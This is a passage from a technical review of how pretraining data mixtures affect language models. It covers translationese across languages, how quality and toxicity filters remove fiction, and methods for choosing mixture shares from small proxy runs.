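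Training data in other languages can also improve a model's performance in English when added after pretraining. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding one other language to English post-training improved English results in 75 per cent of the cases tested. The median gains were 3.4 per cent in mathematics and 0.88 per cent in calling software tools, neither of which tests prose writing.

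### English habits in other languages

A model can score well on tests in a language and still write it like a non-native speaker. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of "A silly thing happened", which becomes *en fånig sak hände* when translated word for word, while a Swede would more naturally write *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). The literal version is understandable, and a reader might notice a problem only after several pages of such sentences. Linguists call this kind of language *translationese*.

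Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, looked for such habits in large collections of text. They asked six open models to describe 3,722 Wikipedia subjects in English, Chinese and French, and compared the results with human-written articles in each language. Their measure of word choice is 0 if two collections use every word equally often and 100 if they have no words in common. Two sets of human-written articles also differ from each other, and that difference serves as the baseline.

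| Language | Two sets of human text | Closest model to human text | Furthest model from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| French | 24.3 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| Chinese | 25.9 | 33.3 | 41.0 |

In English, the best model's word choice was almost as close to human writing as one set of human articles is to another. No model came that close in French or Chinese. The grammar of Llama 3.1's Chinese resembled human English more than human Chinese. For example, a pronoun followed by an auxiliary and a verb (as in "he was named") appeared 175 times in a sample of human English, 10 times in an equally large sample of human Chinese, and 56 times in Llama's Chinese.

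More recently, *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested individual constructions using 5,583 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair have the same meaning, but one uses a native construction and the other uses one borrowed from another language. For example, the French for "I play the cello" is *Je joue du violoncelle* (literally "I play of the cello"), while *Je joue le violoncelle* copies the English. The study compared the probabilities that 39 models assigned to the sentences in each pair, adjusting for length and word frequency. In languages other than English, models often assigned a higher adjusted probability to the English-style sentence.

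To check that the models weren't simply worse at everything except English, Nakai and colleagues ran a comparison entirely in Japanese. They translated constructions literally into Japanese from English and five other languages. The models were worse at distinguishing native Japanese from the English constructions than from the others, which suggests a specific bias towards English.

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to separate human translations from original writing, then applied them to text by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. The models' writing resembled translation in all five languages tested, but less so in English. Since the classifiers still labeled some of the models' English text as translation, part of what they detect may be a general machine style.

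None of these studies shows that a large share of English in pretraining is the cause. Translated text in the training data could also be responsible. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) points out that developers often use translations for instruction tuning because few languages have large native collections. A team that raises its share of French by adding text translated from English could therefore end up with more English habits in its model's French. Guo and colleagues also found that Alibaba's Qwen models wrote less natural Chinese than Llama, although Qwen was probably trained on more Chinese. They suspect synthetic training data, but neither developer has published enough detail to check.

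Foroutan and colleagues trained models on the same 90 billion tokens of other languages and different amounts of English. They measured only the models' loss and benchmark scores, not their writing style, but researchers could use similar models to test the effect of English directly.

### Foreign habits in English

Other languages also seem to influence a model's English, but more weakly. Nakai and colleagues included English sentences with constructions borrowed from other languages, such as "I play of the cello", and models made fewer mistakes on these than on English-style sentences in other languages. This would be expected if the dominant language influences the others most, since 28 of the 39 models were mainly English.

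This evidence doesn't show what would happen to a model trained mostly on another language. None of these studies raised the share of Chinese or French in pretraining and then examined the model's English prose, and none tested whether training on Chinese fiction changes the English stories a model writes.

### Setting the shares

A team that adds languages should first avoid cutting the number of tokens in the languages it already cares about. The surest way is to make the training run longer. For the team with the assistant, one pass over the Polish text and ten over the Icelandic would add 120 billion tokens, or 12 per cent, to a run of 1,000 billion, without reducing the English. If the run can't get longer, English can probably make up as much as about 40 per cent of a mixture of many languages before the model gets much worse at the others.

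For a language with little text, the team should train on that text for at most about ten passes. A very large model should get fewer passes unless the team's own tests support more. The team can then add text in a closely related language with the same writing system, such as Norwegian for Swedish. It should also set a minimum acceptable result for each language, because a good average can hide large losses. If several languages fall short, a larger model or more experts will probably help more than a small adjustment to the shares.

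A team that needs only one language may not need a new mixture. In ATLAS, for models with 2 billion parameters, further training an existing multilingual model gave better results than starting from scratch until the budget reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

For prose style, the evidence supports removing translated and synthetic text before changing the share of English. Preference training can also help. Guo and colleagues trained models to prefer native Chinese answers over versions translated into English and back. This narrowed the gap in grammar between Llama 3.1's answers and human ones by about a fifth on general questions. On essays, which are closer to literary writing, the gap narrowed by at most 7 per cent, and word choice hardly changed.

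There is almost no evidence about literary prose. The experiments that control the share of each language measure loss and benchmark scores in models of at most 8 billion parameters. A model's tendency toward slightly foreign phrasing would barely affect its loss, even on novels. The studies of style use single sentences, encyclopedia entries, parliamentary speeches and short essays, and none covers dialogue, rhythm or narrative voice.

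Human readers may also struggle if they see only one text at a time. Guo and colleagues tried to collect human ratings of naturalness, but their annotators found individual texts hard to judge because the unnatural patterns become obvious only through repetition. The team should therefore check its Polish fiction by asking experienced Polish editors to compare whole batches of stories blind.

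## Checking what a filter removes from other domains

A team sets its shares of code and of each language deliberately, but filtering can also change its data mixture. Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web, and their filters remove some kinds of writing at much higher rates than others. If the team with the programming assistant also adopted a stricter filter when it raised its share of code, the filter might have removed more fiction than the added code displaced.

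Broad "quality" filters change the mix of genres considerably, and they usually raise some test scores and lower others. Filters that remove a single hazardous subject seem to have little effect on unrelated abilities.

### How a filter changes the mixture

Most web text used for training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually extract the text from each page, discard pages that break simple rules, such as a limit on repetition, and delete duplicates. Many then apply a quality filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common form, in which developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of documents they consider good from a large set of ordinary pages. The classifier scores every page, and developers keep only the highest-scoring fraction.

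Nobody chooses a share of fiction in this process, but the share changes whenever the filter keeps fiction at a different rate from other text:

**share after filtering = share before filtering × keep rate for the domain ÷ keep rate for the whole corpus**

Suppose narrative text makes up 30 per cent of a web corpus, and a filter keeps 10 per cent of the narrative text and 40 per cent of everything else. Of every 100 tokens, 3 narrative tokens and 28 others remain, so narrative text now makes up 3/31 of what is left, or about 9.7 per cent.

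In the team's mixture, web text supplied 600 billion tokens before the share of code went up and 424 billion afterwards. If the filtered corpus is still large enough to supply those tokens, the amount of narrative web text would be:

| Share of code | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 180 billion tokens | 58 billion tokens |
| 40% | 127 billion tokens | 41 billion tokens |

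With these invented keep rates, the filter alone cuts narrative web text by two-thirds, while the extra code alone cuts it by less than a third. The team's table of shares would show only the change in code.

### What the classifier counts as good

A quality score mostly measures how closely a page resembles the documents the developers chose as good examples. For GPT-3, those examples were Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher. Each effect was modest. After allowing for other factors, a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with a degree went with a rise of about one point in the average score, on a scale from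 0 to 100.

Subject and style made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A first-person short story would probably lose points for both its length and its pronouns.

The filter gave Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower scores than Pulitzer-winning novels and non-fiction, and lower scores than a collection of fan fiction. It also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites.

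A filter's reference documents affect which pages it keeps. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to identify its creator. When only the top-scoring 10 per cent of all pages were kept, a classifier with books among its reference documents kept 24 per cent of the pages from sites about writing and books. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone instead kept the most pages from sites about research and film. This suggests that adding novels to the reference set could help a filter keep more fiction, although a site about writing may contain author biographies and book news rather than stories.

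Simple rules can also remove particular genres. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, Hugging Face's public collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. One of its rules rejects a page if at least 10 per cent of its characters are in duplicated lines, and another does so if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Both are sensible ways to remove menus and lists, but they could also remove verse. In a song with three eight-line verses, each followed by the same four-line chorus, 8 of the 36 lines (22 per cent) repeat earlier ones, so the song would probably fail the first rule. A poem with very short lines would fail the second.

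### What educational filtering gains and loses

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Penedo and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a focus on primary and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a classifier that needs much less compute to reproduce these scores, and kept pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 per cent. A minimum score of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

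In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the filter raised scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, from 33 to 37 per cent. Scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46 to 57 per cent. The developers chose a minimum of 3 as the best compromise between tests like these and others such as HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes.

Models trained on the filtered data, FineWeb-Edu, were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while those trained on all of FineWeb were better at predicting general web pages and Reddit posts. Filtering web pages can therefore make a model better at predicting code and worse at predicting informal prose, even if the share of code in the training data stays the same.

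Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured these changes in genre directly. They sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, including creative writing, which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. They then compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with another popular one, DCLM-fasttext, which was trained, according to *SmolLM2* (2025), to recognise text that resembles answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They used each classifier to select about 30 billion of the highest-scoring tokens.

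| Kind of page | Share of the corpus | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Both selections kept about 15 per cent of the corpus. By the formula above, the FineWeb-Edu classifier kept about 10 per cent of the creative writing, and DCLM-fasttext kept about 43 per cent. The FineWeb-Edu classifier therefore reduced the share of creative writing in the data, which is consistent with the claim that "quality filters remove fiction", but DCLM-fasttext increased it.

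The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each selection and another on a random sample of the corpus:

| Test | Random sample | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
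| Social IQa (motives and feelings) | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Both filters helped on average. FineWeb-Edu gained most on school knowledge and lost a little on scenes, objects and people, the closest of these subjects to fiction. The losses are only 1 to 2 points, so any one of them could be noise, but tests for SmolLM2 showed a similar trade-off. FineWeb-Edu was better on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM was better on HellaSwag and another commonsense test. The blend chosen for SmolLM2 was 60 per cent FineWeb-Edu and 40 per cent DCLM.

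### Changed shares and changed pages

A filter changes both how much of each genre remains and which pages represent it. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues sampled random pages from the original corpus, matching the mix of topics and formats that each filter had produced. Matching the mix alone gave 84 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement in test scores but only 35 per cent of DCLM-fasttext's, so most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit came from selecting particular pages within each category.

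Loss on ordinary web text shows a different pattern. It was about 3.60 bits per token without a quality filter, 3.88 with FineWeb-Edu and 3.81 with DCLM-fasttext. Copying only the filters' category proportions gave 3.69 and 3.64 respectively, so most of the increase with each filter came from which pages it selected within categories.

Even if a team restores its original share of fiction, the stories that pass an educational filter may be unusual, for example because most were written for classrooms. The higher share of creative writing under DCLM-fasttext doesn't guarantee better fiction either, since that classifier selects text that resembles helpful answers and explanations.

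Developers still use such filters, sometimes more strictly as training goes on. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept the top half of pages by educational score in one late phase and the top 35 per cent in the next, and also selected pages on subjects such as science and technical documentation. Because data seen late in training can have a large effect, a team that adopts this schedule should check the mix of genres in each phase, not just the average across phases. Fan and colleagues also warn that strict educational filtering can make a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right, even when its accuracy is preserved.

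A filter can remove more from some domains than others for reasons other than subject matter. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a classifier removed 24.8 per cent of the documents that had passed earlier rules. It removed adult pages, online communities, games and reference pages at the highest rates, and hardly affected pages about religion or clothing. But the main reason for rejection was damaged text, such as garbled characters and broken sentences. If the rejected games pages contain good writing that the extraction software mangled, better extraction would help more than a looser filter.

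### Toxic text and books

The broadest set of experiments on filters is now fairly old. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4, an earlier collection of web pages. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared its scores with those of a model trained on all of C4.

| Pages removed | Amount removed | Change in average score | Change on questions about books |
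|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 9% | +2.5 | −2.2 |
| Lowest quality | 54% | +0.7 | −6.7 |
| Highest quality | 27% | −3.1 | +2.1 |
| Most toxic | 2% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Most toxic | 39% | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Least toxic | 8% | +1.7 | +3.8 |

Quality filtering improved the average score but made the models worse at questions about books. This is weak evidence that the filter removed fiction, given the results of another experiment in the same study. Removing all the books from the Pile, a collection from 22 sources, lowered the average score by 2.7 and commonsense scores by 6.5, but raised scores on questions about books by 1.0. Success on those questions evidently doesn't depend much on having books in the training data, so they are a poor substitute for a test of fiction. The fall in commonsense scores is more useful because it suggests that books can help a model with tasks that have little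 to do with literature.

Toxicity filters are a more obvious threat to fiction. They usually use a classifier to detect insults, threats, profanity and sexual content, all of which appear in novels. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile by this measure, although a quality classifier rated them highly. A team that filters out toxic text could therefore remove novels because of what their characters say, even if it wants the model to write good fiction.

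A filter that keeps or rejects whole documents is especially likely to reject long ones. The original version of C4 left out any page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Suppose that each passage of 1,000 words has a 2 per cent chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others. The rule would reject 2 per cent of 1,000-word pages but about 80 per cent of 80,000-word novels. A team can avoid this by scoring passages separately and removing only the worst ones, or by rejecting a document only when listed words exceed a set share of its text.

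Longpre and colleagues found that heavy toxicity filtering made models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. According to Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto's *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that toxic pretraining data gives a model better internal representations, which make toxic behaviour easier to remove during post-training. Li and colleagues tested this on models with 1 billion parameters. Those trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but had a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability after the researchers corrected them.

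This result weakens the case for removing every violent or obscene page before pretraining. But it concerns toxicity, not storytelling, and it doesn't justify adding abusive text without a plan to correct the model later. If a finished assistant avoids dark themes, safety training might also be responsible.

### Narrow filters for hazardous knowledge

Some developers filter pretraining data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had much less knowledge of the subject, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach it. The researchers observed no decline in unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in a prompt.

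Anthropic reported a similar experiment in 2025 with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of hazardous knowledge, filtering reduced the model's margin over random guessing by about a third, and it left the model's useful abilities intact.

These results are consistent with the losses from quality filters, because the two kinds of filter remove different amounts and kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier rejected more than 90 per cent of FineWeb, including pages on almost every subject. A hazard filter is meant to remove a small amount of text on one subject, most of it technical. The toxicity experiments suggest that the amount removed matters even for filters of the same kind, since removing the most toxic 2 per cent of pages did no measurable harm on average, but removing 39 per cent clearly did.

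A narrow filter is likely to remove little creative writing. Suppose it rejects 1 per cent of a corpus, and one-tenth of the rejected text is creative writing flagged by mistake. If creative writing makes up 1.9 per cent of the corpus, as in the data of Wettig and colleagues, the filter removes about 5 per cent of it, whereas the FineWeb-Edu classifier removed about 90 per cent.

An average loss of 5 per cent could still include a serious loss in one genre. For example, a filter for biological weapons content might reject most thrillers about engineered plagues but keep romances. General benchmarks probably wouldn't detect this, so a finding of "no decline in unrelated abilities" applies only to the abilities that the researchers tested.

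None of the studies in this section asked readers to judge stories written by models trained with and without a filter. The closest they came was testing models on questions about books and everyday scenes, and measuring loss on general web text. They show that a filter can remove a lot of creative writing, but not how much worse the model's stories become.

### How strict a filter should be

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Sedova and colleagues compared filters of different strictness in mixtures that also contained unfiltered text. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss on high-quality text was 2.33 with pages from roughly the top 10 per cent by quality score, and 2.80 with pages from the top 1 per cent. The narrower selection did worse, even though its pages were better, because the model saw each of them too many times.

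Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough computing power would need a filter at all. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 per cent of it. They trained models of various sizes on each version for many passes and measured loss on general web text, educational text and synthetic text.

Small models did better with filtered data, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any of the five filtered ones. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words had been randomly shuffled. As with added languages, extra capacity probably prevents most of the harm.

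This doesn't mean that developers should stop filtering now. The strictest version contained only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on it saw the same text far more often than a real model would. Mohri and colleagues also estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on moderately filtered data only at about 10^30 calculations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. But the result does change the balance of risks, because a large model is probably harmed little by a few bad pages that slip through a loose filter, but it can't learn from good fiction that a strict filter removes.

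### Auditing a filter

A team that suspects its filter can check it in three steps, starting with the cheapest.

The team should label a random sample of unfiltered pages by genre and calculate the share of each genre that the filter keeps. It should count tokens as well as pages, because a novel and a product description each count as one page even though the novel has far more tokens.

The labels need to describe a page's format as well as its topic. In Wettig and colleagues' scheme, a book excerpt about a first date has the topic "social life", while the topic "literature" covers criticism and philosophy. An audit by topic alone could therefore miss the loss of nearly all fiction. Labeling format should take fairly little work because their format classifiers are public, but the team should check some of the labels by hand.

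The sample has to be large enough for rare genres. If 1.9 per cent of pages are creative writing, a sample of 1,000 pages contains only about 19. A sample of 10,000 contains about 190, enough to estimate a keep rate of 10 per cent to within about 4 points either way. The team should repeat the calculation after each stage of cleaning, because an earlier rule may have removed the fiction before it reached the classifier.

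The share of pages a filter keeps doesn't show whether the stories it rejected were any good. To check, experienced readers should look at perhaps 100 rejected narrative pages mixed with 100 accepted ones, without knowing which are which. If they judge 30 of the rejected pages worth keeping, and the filter removed 10 billion tokens of narrative text, it probably removed around 3 billion useful tokens. The readers should also note why the other pages are bad, since damaged text, spam and dull writing need different remedies.

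Penedo and colleagues found a serious mistake this way while removing duplicates from FineWeb. Their method had kept about 10 per cent of the text in one old snapshot of the web. They trained one model on the kept text and another on text they had removed, and the second model performed better. When they looked at the pages, they found that the kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, and they changed the method.

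**Train matched models.** Only training runs can show whether the filter affects the model's fiction. A comparison with and without the filter answers the practical question, and two more runs help to explain the result:

| Run | Genre shares | Pages within each genre |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Original | Random |
| Full filter | Changed by the filter | Highest-scoring |
| Filter's shares only | Changed by the filter | Random |
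| Filter within genres | Original | Highest-scoring |

All four runs should use the same number of tokens and start with a corpus large enough that none of them has to repeat text. The team can then compare the fiction from each run using the same measures as in a test of code. If the third run is about as bad at fiction as the second, the changed shares are enough to explain the harm. If the fourth run is about as bad as the second, the filter is choosing the wrong pages within each genre.

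Wettig and colleagues used 183 GPU-hours to train each of their models on 29 billion tokens. Training four versions at that size, with three seeds each, would take about 2,200 GPU-hours, far less than the tests of code shares described earlier. As with code, a much larger model might give different results.

If changed shares are the problem, the team can keep the filter but set the share of each genre first, then take the highest-scoring pages within each one. The filter then ranks stories only against other stories. Wettig and colleagues tried this with shares they had chosen to improve MMLU and HellaSwag. Combined with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the method raised the average score from 54.2 to 56.2 and the HellaSwag score from 56.0 to 62.5. But their shares included only 0.3 per cent creative writing, less than either filter had left by itself. A team that cares about fiction has to set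 that share itself or include fiction among the tests it uses to choose the mixture.

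## Predicting a mixture's effect from small training runs

Because training a full-size model on every candidate mixture would cost too much, developers train small *proxy models* on different mixtures and use the results to choose the large model's mixture. This often works well for the skills they measure, but few developers measure fiction, and a search for the best mixture can cut any domain that doesn't affect the score. Small runs can also mislead when a source is scarce, because they repeat it fewer times than the full run will.

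Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that the simplest methods assume mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models. The losses can differ, as long as the best mixture for the small model is also among the best for the large one.

### Reweighting with one proxy model

*DoReMi* (2023) adjusts the weight of each domain while a small model trains. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture, such as shares proportional to the amount of text.
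2. Train a proxy model of the same size and compare its loss on each domain with the reference model's. The difference is the *excess loss*, an estimate of how much the proxy can still improve on that domain.
3. After each batch, raise the weights of domains with high excess loss and lower the others.
4. Average the weights over the whole proxy run, and use the averages as the large model's shares.

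The update in the third step multiplies each weight by an exponential and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

**new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × excess loss)**

Suppose code and fiction start with equal weights, the step size is 1, and the excess loss is 0.1 for code and 0.3 for fiction. Fiction's weight then rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The method needs the reference model because some text is hard for any model to predict. Without it, the method would keep adding weight to the least predictable text, even if the model could learn nothing more from that text.

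Weights found this way improved models 30 times larger than the proxy and made training on the Pile 2.6 times faster. The method also gives fiction some protection if the team lists novels as a separate domain. If novels are grouped under "web text", only the average loss on all web text counts.

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that several mixing methods choose each domain's share of the training data to minimise average loss, using an assumed relationship between shares and loss that they often estimate inaccurately. The paper's own method keeps re-estimating this relationship during the full training run.

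### Regression over many small runs

*RegMix* (2024) treats choosing a mixture as a prediction problem. Its developers trained 512 tiny models, each on 1 billion tokens from a different random mixture of 17 domains in the Pile. They then fitted a regression model to predict a validation loss from each domain's share of the mixture, applied it to a large pool of simulated mixtures, and trained a larger model on the one with the lowest predicted loss.

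The regression model, LightGBM, combines many decision trees. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) reanalysed the public results and found that LightGBM's predictions ranked 64 new mixtures well, with a rank correlation of 0.962, even for models with 1 billion parameters.

The *RegMix* models supposedly had 1 million parameters, a size that was unreliable in the *Olmix* experiments. Chen and colleagues checked the public *RegMix* code and found that the models had closer to 15 million parameters, which was large enough in their own tests, so the two results don't conflict.

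A regression is most reliable near the mixtures used to fit it. In eight consecutive mixtures listed in *RegMix*, the share of GitHub code ranges from 1.2 to 29.1 per cent, but the share of public-domain books never exceeds 5.7 per cent and rounds to zero in three. If the other mixtures are similar, the results give little basis for predicting the effect of a mixture with 15 per cent books.

### Fitted mixture laws

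Ye and colleagues proposed a specific formula in *Data Mixing Laws*, first published in 2024. Chen and colleagues give it in this form:

**loss on domain i = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + tᵢ₂p₂ + … + tᵢₘpₘ)**

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m sources. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that the mixture can't change, kᵢ sets the size of the rest, and each coefficient t measures how one source affects the loss on domain i. With a coefficient of −3, adding ten percentage points of a source multiplies the changeable part by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, ignoring the effect of the data it replaces. The next ten points shrink what remains by the same proportion, so they lower the loss by less.

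Because the shares add up to one, adding the same number to every coefficient for a domain has the same effect as changing kᵢ. Only the differences between coefficients matter, and they describe what happens when one source replaces another. A fitted law therefore summarises fixed-budget tests, so if its coefficients suggest that code is bad for fiction, we can't tell from them whether code displaced more useful data or interfered with learning from it.

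The formula has no term for model size. Ye and colleagues trained proxies on 20 mixtures at four sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters, and used the trend across sizes and training steps to predict the losses of a larger model. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its law. It reports better benchmark results with less compute, in models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion process each token.

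*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes another law. In all four of the paper's test settings, mixtures from this law gave a lower loss than those from the exponential law and three other methods. The exponential law is still useful for showing how the choice of objective affects the result, because a small case can be solved by hand.

### A worked example with code, web text and fiction

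Suppose a team has fitted the law to three domains, with loss in bits per byte. All the numbers here are invented. The constant cᵢ is 0.30 for code, 0.70 for web text and 0.75 for fiction, and kᵢ is 0.5 for all three. The coefficients are:

| Loss on | Share of code | Share of web text | Share of fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Web text | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Fiction | 0 | −1 | −3 |

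If the team scores only code and web text, the best mixture contains no fiction, because replacing fiction with web text lowers the loss on both scored domains. Code and web text then have symmetrical effects, so each makes up half of the mixture. The loss on fiction is 0.75 + 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or 1.053.

If the team scores all three domains equally, the best mixture is about 26 per cent code, 48 per cent web text and 26 per cent fiction. The table also shows two compromises:

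| Objective | Code, web, fiction | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Loss on fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and web text only | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.368 | 0.768 | 1.053 |
| All three, with fiction at one-third weight | 34%, 66%, 0% | 0.393 | 0.749 | 1.009 |
| All three equally | 26%, 48%, 26% | 0.442 | 0.771 | 0.892 |
| Code and web text only, but at least 10% fiction | 47.5%, 42.5%, 10% | 0.379 | 0.779 | 0.992 |

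An optimiser does not protect a domain that is absent from its objective, and giving that domain a small weight may not protect it either. When fiction has one-third of the weight in the objective, it still gets no share of the mixture, because web text helps fiction a little and also helps the other two domains. With these coefficients, fiction enters the mixture only when its weight exceeds about 0.38. Setting a minimum share for fiction is more dependable. In the last row, the minimum share lowers the loss on fiction by 0.061 and raises the losses on the other two domains by only 0.011 each.

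A real comparison shows a similar trade-off between code and books. *Chameleon* (2025) describes a mixing method that needs only one proxy model, and compares the shares this method chose with those published in *Data Mixing Laws* by training 684-million-parameter models on the SlimPajama collection. It measures *perplexity*, the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict, so lower is better. The shares from *Data Mixing Laws* gave a lower perplexity on code (4.01, against 4.20 for *Chameleon*) but a higher one on books (45.06 against 39.23). The difference on books is about 0.2 bits per token. However, *Data Mixing Laws* chose its shares for a different collection, the Pile, so the comparison may be unfair to its method.

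### How Olmix chooses a mixture

Chen and colleagues tested each step of the regression approach while developing the mixture for Olmo 3. They trained proxy models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each and checked the results in models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains, not with its square as earlier researchers had assumed. The recommended minimum for m domains is 3(m + 1) runs, or 75 for 24 domains. The best type of regression depended on the number of runs, which may explain why earlier researchers each favoured a different one. A simpler law called BiMix fitted best with 25 runs, the exponential law fitted best with 75 or more, and LightGBM needed more than 118 for a good fit.

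Fitting a separate law to each test task also worked better than fitting one law to the average. The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best in practice, because searching for the lowest prediction tends to pick mixtures whose loss was predicted too low. Adding a penalty for moving far from the original proportions gave better models.

#### What the objective measures

The method minimises average bits per byte, the measure described earlier for fiction, on the correct answers to 52 equally weighted test tasks. Seven are in mathematics and 19 in programming, including the same kind of exercise in 17 languages. Most of the others are question-answering tests.

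None of the tasks requires the model to write prose. The closest is Lambada, the last-word test based on novels, which makes up less than 2 per cent of the objective, the same share as exercises in MATLAB. One of the reading tests includes questions about stories, but it scores only short answers.

In an experiment with 64 domains, the optimised mixtures moved strongly towards code and mathematics:

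| Source | Original share | All shares recalculated | Some shares reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code collection | 2.2% | 18.7% | 27.7% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Web pages about literature | 5.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Web pages about entertainment | 7.1% | 5.6% | 2.2% |

The share of mathematics stopped at 13.6 per cent only because the researchers allowed at most four passes over any source. When they loosened this limit step by step in a separate experiment, the share of web pages about software development rose and the share about literature fell. The researchers suggest that literature had received a larger share under the tighter limits mainly because more useful data had run out.

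None of these rows measures fiction directly, since stories can appear under many topics and the "code" collection includes Markdown, which contains a lot of prose. The last two columns are still relevant to a team that cares about fiction. The two methods improved the average score by almost the same amount, 12.2 and 12.0 per cent over the original proportions, although one mixture had nearly twice the other's share of literature. If many mixtures score about equally well, a team can choose one with more fiction and give up little on its other goals.

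#### Reusing shares when the data change

Developers add, remove and revise sources throughout a project, and repeating the whole search for a good mixture each time takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the ratios between unchanged sources fixed and treat those sources as a single domain. Suppose a mixture has three sources with shares of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, and the team adds a fourth. The team then has to find only the new source's share. If that is 60 per cent, the old sources' shares fall to 10, 10 and 20 per cent.

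Over five updates, this method achieved 95 per cent of the full improvement with 216 proxy runs instead of 832. It worked less well when the old and new sources affected the same tasks. After adding the code collection, for instance, the researchers also had to recalculate the share of web pages about software development. Recalculating a few such shares raised the number of runs to 272 and the improvement to 98 per cent.

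Like the team's original decision to shrink every source in proportion, reuse lowers the share of books without anyone testing how that affects fiction.

### Interactions between domains

Mao and Du point out that statisticians have long studied this kind of problem under the name *mixture experiments*, for instance when choosing the proportions of ingredients in food. A standard model for them has a term for each ingredient and a term for each pair:

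**loss = sum of (βᵢ × shareᵢ) + sum over pairs of (βᵢⱼ × shareᵢ × shareⱼ)**

A negative βᵢⱼ means that training on both sources gives a lower loss than their separate effects would suggest. Mao and Du fitted this model to the 512 *RegMix* runs, using a method that sets weak terms to zero. Of the 136 possible pairs, 63 kept a nonzero term, and 51 of those terms were negative. The four largest effects all came from pairing general web text with another source: scientific papers (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), legal opinions (−2.31) and GitHub code (−2.24). Pairing web text with books also had a negative term, but a smaller one.

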